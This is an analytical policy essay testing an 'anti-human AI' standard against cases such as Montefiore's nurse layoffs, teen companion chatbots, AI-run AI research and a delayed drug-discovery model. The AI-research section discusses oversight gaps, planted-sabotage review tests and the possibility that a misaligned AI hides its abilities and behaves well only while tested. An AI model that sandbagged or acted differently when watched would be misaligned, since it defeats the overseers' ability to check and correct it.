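### What the polls show

Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a poll on the Declaration's ideas that FLI commissioned from Tavern Research. The firm questioned 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. Respondents read six pairs of opposing statements and chose the one in each pair they agreed with more. In the last pair, 80% chose a statement that AI should serve people and not replace them, 10% chose one favouring fast progress with few restrictions, and 10% weren't sure. Trump voters preferred the first statement by 73% to 14%.

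The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points, about what a simple random sample of 435 people would give. With a gap of 70 points, that matters much less than the wording. The first statement combines human control with honest claims, protection for children, privacy and accountability, without mentioning any drawbacks. Choosing the second meant opposing "heavy rules" and agreeing that markets should decide what works. Neither statement fits someone who favours strict rules for children's chatbots and light ones for accounting software. In the published questionnaire, the pro-human statement also came first in every pair, so respondents may have been choosing it out of habit by the sixth pair.

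Mentioning a drawback in a poll question can turn majority support into minority support. In January 2003, the Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support was 43%.

A sponsor also chooses which results to emphasise, and FLI had an interest in these. It launched an advertising campaign for AI regulation that same month, with a budget of up to $8 million, according to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. The summary at the top of Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten voters want companies held accountable for harms, but the figure was 72% in the pair of statements about accountability. The 69% support for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree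 that it can be safe also deserves some caution, because 24% weren't sure, which is a lot for a question that offered no opposing argument.

Majorities are still large when polls ask plainer questions. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less.

The best independent comparison comes from the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel in September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. That resembles FLI's result, but people rated each priority separately, so they could call both human control and innovation very important. The poll therefore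 confirms that Americans want human control, but not that they would choose it over faster progress by eight to one.

Neither poll measured what people would give up, which is what a legislator most needs to know before voting on a clause like the one above. It would be more useful to ask people whether benefits offices should keep enough trained staff to operate without AI if doing so used up a sixth of the savings.

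## Trying the standard on real cases

Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, made a choice of this kind in 2026. Twelve of its registered nurses worked in utilization review, reading patients' charts and making the case for insurers to pay for treatment. When they came back from a 41-day strike in February, they had to use a new Datavant tool that shortens this process. They assumed it would help clear the backlog from the strike, according to Prism's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* (2026), but managers kept it after case numbers returned to normal. On 28 May the hospital told all twelve nurses by letter that their jobs would end in 45 days.

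The two sides disagree about whether AI replaced the nurses. Montefiore calls the tool a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process", and one nurse said management had told them Datavant isn't AI, according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026). But Datavant's website calls it an AI platform. The strike had won the nurses a clause requiring the hospital to meet them to "avoid those impacts" if AI reduces staffing or undermines patient care. The clause may not apply because executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, according to Hughes's *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (2026). The union has filed one grievance about the lack of a meeting and another because it suspects that managers are doing some of the nurses' old work. Neither had led to a ruling by 8 December,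 according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026).

The species isn't at risk here, but there is some disempowerment, because a clause that an employer can escape by not asking its supplier a question protects the nurses much less than they thought. Some human skill and judgement is also lost. One of the twelve, Marilyn Shuler, had worked at Montefiore for 39 years. But the hospital can probably still reverse its decision, since the nurses can use their seniority to claim other jobs there, though some are retiring instead.

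Whether patients are worse off depends on how often insurers now refuse to pay, but the overall approval rate could hide harm to some patients. Suppose that 90% of cases are simple, and that the software raises approvals from 95% to 97% in simple cases but lowers them from 80% to 65% in complicated ones. The overall approval rate rises from 93.5% to 93.8%, even though insurers refuse more of the sickest patients. Shuler says most of her cases were complicated. If she is right, any such harm should show up in the overall rate too.

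The nurses asked the hospital to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review", according to NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026). That would protect complicated cases, but Cuffari (2026) points out in *US Nursing Strikes Highlight Systemic Challenges* that checking AI's work adds to nurses' duties. NYSNA's magazine reports that nurses at South Shore, another New York hospital, won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it. A clause that applied whenever any new technology eliminated jobs would be harder to evade than either, since nobody would have to decide what counts as AI.

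### A companion chatbot for teenagers

Suppose a company opens a companion chatbot to 13- to 17-year-olds, as Character.AI did until late 2025. The clearest objection is that the chatbot damages human life if teenagers confide in it instead of learning to make friends. They lose little influence, though attachment can make the chatbot harder to quit. The effect on welfare is uncertain, because the chatbot might comfort many users and badly harm a few.

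A year-long randomised trial could reverse the verdict if teenagers with the chatbot ended up less lonely and saw their friends as often. But a trial can miss rare harms. If one user in 10,000 comes to serious harm, a trial that gives 2,000 teenagers the chatbot has an 82% chance of finding no cases, while ten million users would have about a thousand. The company would therefore have to report serious incidents after release as well.

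The rule's scope also matters. On the podcast Talk Easy, Harris discussed ChatGPT's role in the death of Adam Raine, a teenager. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so a law that covered only companion apps might not have applied to it.

### AI that does AI research

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Dario Amodei expects AI that improves itself to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", perhaps as soon as late 2026. Suppose a company works towards this by letting AI agents write 1,000 changes a week to the code that trains its next model, but its staff have time to read only 100. If they choose which to read at random, they have a one in ten chance of seeing any particular bad change.

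This could bring enormous gains in welfare. But if the staff can no longer understand what the agents are doing or continue without them, it is anti-human in the sense of disempowerment and fails the strict test of whether people can change course. It also carries some risk of replacement, and the researchers' skills would fade. The verdict would change if evidence showed that reviewers reliably catch sabotage the company has planted, and that staff can switch the agents off and train a sound model from an earlier version.

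Even those results would need careful interpretation. Amodei has said that everyone in the industry would know if a company had such a system. Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its abilities, and that existing AI systems are beginning to show the situational awareness needed to do so. An AI that recognised it was being tested could behave well until the test ended.

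### A dividend without a say

In this invented case, a government pays every adult $30,000 a year out of AI profits. An appointed board that voters can't remove runs the fund and supervises the AI companies. People's welfare improves, and the effect on their relationships and sense of purpose depends on how they use their time. But they are disempowered, permanently if the board can't be abolished.

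The dividend itself is not anti-human. If AI is going to take people's wages anyway, refusing the money leaves them just as powerless and much poorer. The legislator should keep the payments and change the board. Alaskans could at least make their dividend an election issue.

The verdict would change if voters could dismiss the board and enforce the result. Owning shares in the companies would not necessarily give citizens this power. If citizens held 20% of the votes and the founders held 51%, the founders would win even if every citizen voted against them.

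### Delaying a drug-discovery model

In April 2026, OpenAI released a model for biology and drug discovery only to organisations it had vetted, which were at first in the United States (Tolomia, *OpenAI is launching a specialized AI model for drug discovery*, 2026). It opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), so a laboratory in Brazil, for example, waited about five months.

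The reason for caution is that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon", as a Google DeepMind researcher warned (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). How much biological AI helps an attacker is contested, according to Hattab (2026) in *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence*.

Delay harms people too. About 170,000 people die every day, or 25 million in five months, but very few of those deaths could be blamed on a delay like this one, because faster discovery shortens only part of drug development. Getting a drug through trials takes about a decade and costs more than $1 billion, and about 90% of candidates fail (Bloomberg Law, *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away*, 2026). No AI-designed drug had full American approval by October (IntuitionLabs, *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals*,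 2026). One of the most advanced entered its final stage of trials only in July (Chung, *AI-designed Drug Rentosertib Advances Into Phase III Trial for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, 2026).

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the delay must reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic. Suppose the model will lead to a drug that saves 20,000 lives a year, and that a five-month delay in access delays the drug by the full five months. About 8,300 patients would die as a result. If a pandemic would kill 10 million people, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of one by more than 1 in 1,200. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, or will wait five months, the patients would still die but the delay wouldn't prevent a pandemic.

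| Decision | Replacement | Disempowerment | Lost welfare | Damaged human life | Overall verdict, and what would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montefiore's nurses | No | Slight | Unknown | Some | Not shown to be anti-human, but it would be if patients with complicated cases lost cover |
| Teenagers' chatbot | No | Slight | Uncertain; severe for a few | Probably | Probably anti-human, unless a long trial and incident reports show that users benefit |
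| AI doing AI research | Some risk | Yes, if staff lose the ability to check or stop it | Possibly a large gain | Some lost skill | Anti-human, unless staff catch planted sabotage and can continue without the AI |
| Dividend without a say | No | Yes | No, a gain | Mixed | Anti-human because of the board, unless voters can remove it |
| Delayed drug model | No | No | Yes for patients, no if it prevents enough misuse | No | Not anti-human, unless the delay has no end or little effect on misuse |

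### How the standard goes wrong

A standard that protects people's influence can easily protect whoever has influence now. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion but 20% for one that earns $10 million, so the large company may welcome the rule. Professions can benefit similarly from rules that reserve work for their members. A remedy is suspect if it clearly helps its sponsors but has no measurable benefit for anyone else. Legislators can guard against this by basing duties on how dangerous a system is, and by letting a rule expire unless someone shows that it has helped the public.

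The standard can also treat present arrangements as the human norm. Utilization review exists because American hospitals have to persuade insurers to pay, and a country that financed hospitals differently might not need the job. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test, proposed in 2006, is a useful check. Someone who thinks it would be bad to have fewer nurses doing this work should consider whether it would be good to have more. If neither change would help, they should explain why twelve is the right number. There may be a good answer, such as the disruption to people who planned their lives around the job, but that justifies generous notice and retraining rather than keeping the job forever.

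People who ignore the harms of delay tend to list only the harms that a pause would prevent. A proposal to delay something should therefore estimate who would be hurt by waiting, set a date on which the delay ends unless someone renews it, and offer early access to users who can show that they are safe. GPT-Rosalind's release offered such users early access.

The most dangerous error is to apply the label "anti-human" to people. Campaigners already come close to this. Ekō's petition for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* says that billionaires such as Musk and Altman treat "the entire world as a laboratory", while Messer says most people who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous" because that makes them important. Private citizens are entitled to say such things, but a government can investigate and prosecute the people it labels. The House Un-American Activities Committee, created in 1938,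 never had a settled definition of "un-American". In 1947 it questioned screenwriters and directors about their politics, and ten who refused to answer later went to prison for contempt of Congress.

"Anti-human" would be an even more convenient accusation, because it makes an opponent sound like an enemy of everyone. A government might use it against a company that refused to build surveillance software, or a union that opposed automating a ministry. The best protection is to keep the word out of statutes and make laws about specific acts, which the accused can dispute in court. Those laws should also apply to the government's own use of AI.

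### The case for speed

In *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, Neil Siefring, a senior fellow at the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, applies the label "pro-human" to people who want to adopt AI quickly. He argues that the most pro-human societies have adopted new tools and governed them wisely, as with the printing press, electricity and antibiotics. He asks whether a technology's "net effect" expands health, knowledge, productivity and opportunity. He says AI can, for example, detect disease earlier and give poor children the individual tutoring that only rich families could afford. He accepts safeguards against serious risks, but warns that a patchwork of state laws would slow useful products and favour large companies that can afford to comply.

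Siefring is right about the patchwork, and much of the rest of his argument is compatible with what Harris wants. He even says that AI tutors should complement teachers, not replace them. But the net-effect test adds up gains and leaves out who can still change course, so the guardian future would score well on health, knowledge and productivity. Siefring is confident that people can govern the tools they create, which his opponents doubt. Antibiotics are poor evidence on this question because they can't take over anyone's decisions.

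The history of medicine supports caution in some cases and speed in others. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration held up approval of thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, which spared most American families a drug that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children elsewhere. But the agency also made American heart patients wait years for uses of beta blockers that European doctors had already adopted.

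Bostrom makes a more careful case for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and cures ageing. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

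(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. When he allows safety research to reduce the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most. For many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military projects or less scrupulous countries.

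Bostrom raises a serious challenge to anyone who assumes delay does no harm. He points out that old, sick and poor people have the least to lose from an early launch and the most to gain, so a healthy campaigner who asks for twenty more years is asking some of them to die before the launch.

But the 97% figure depends on averaging. A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, so the formula ranks it above a certain 40, though very few people would choose it. Bostrom's later models, which give less weight to distant or additional years, support more caution. The analysis also covers only people alive now. In the forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse that stance all things considered, and his "Astronomical Waste", which counts future generations, supports patience. Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid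 majority of the world's population should agree first, though a majority still couldn't consent for the rest.

Harris's reply to optimists is that "the upsides don't prevent the downsides". In The Singju Post's transcript, he asks what growth of 15% a year would be worth if the same AI could produce cyberweapons that brought down the financial system. He slightly overstates this, because some benefits do prevent harms. AI that designs vaccines could help to stop an engineered pathogen. But he is right that benefits can't make up for a catastrophe that destroys the society that would have enjoyed them. Risks that look worth taking one at a time can also accumulate. If a society accepts a 5% risk of ruin from each of twenty AI systems, its chance of surviving all twenty is only 36% (0.95²⁰).

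The size of the risk still matters. Nobody should withhold a good cancer drug because of a one in a billion chance of disaster, so Harris's argument can't replace an estimate of the risk.

### People using AI against people

A different objection is that the phrase "anti-human AI" draws attention to AI instead of the people who misuse it. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is much more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. He thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight a hostile AI with friendly ones.

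Intelligent agents don't reliably care about others, as many clever tyrants have shown, and friendly AIs would help only if they were about as capable as the hostile one. But Franzen's main worry is reasonable, and the standard can cover it. If a government uses AI to silence a minority, that minority is disempowered even though humans gave all the orders.

His objection matters more for the choice of remedy. The obvious protection against misuse is to restrict who can use a system, but protection against loss of control also requires limits on what companies build. Restricting access can also concentrate power. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes giving vetted developers and US government partners access to the company's biology model so that defenders have an advantage. That makes sense against terrorists, but it doesn't protect against a dangerous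 approved user, so somebody independent has to watch the approved users too.

### When a narrower test does better

The standard is most useful for decisions that could take away an ability people would need later, because other laws often don't cover this. Consumer law mostly requires that customers know what they are buying and that it works. Competition law deals with whether companies have rivals, but five competing companies could all hand their research to AI. Safety law deals mainly with injuries, but a benefits office can lose the last person who knows how to run it and no one is injured. Asking whether people could still take over again can settle these decisions, at least if someone tests the answer. It also settles the dividend case, because people still couldn't remove the board, however much money they received.

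Narrower tests usually work better when a harm is familiar or reversible. Under product-safety law, a regulator can require trials and incident reports for a chatbot aimed at teenagers, and order changes to it, without deciding what friendship is for. Biosecurity rules can specify who may use a drug-discovery model and what they must report. If an AI company tried to buy its closest rival, competition authorities would already know how to investigate.

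At Montefiore, an arbitrator can decide whether the hospital broke its contract, and a health regulator can check whether insurers are refusing more claims. Neither has to decide whether the software is anti-human, and asking them to would only add a dispute over what the term means.
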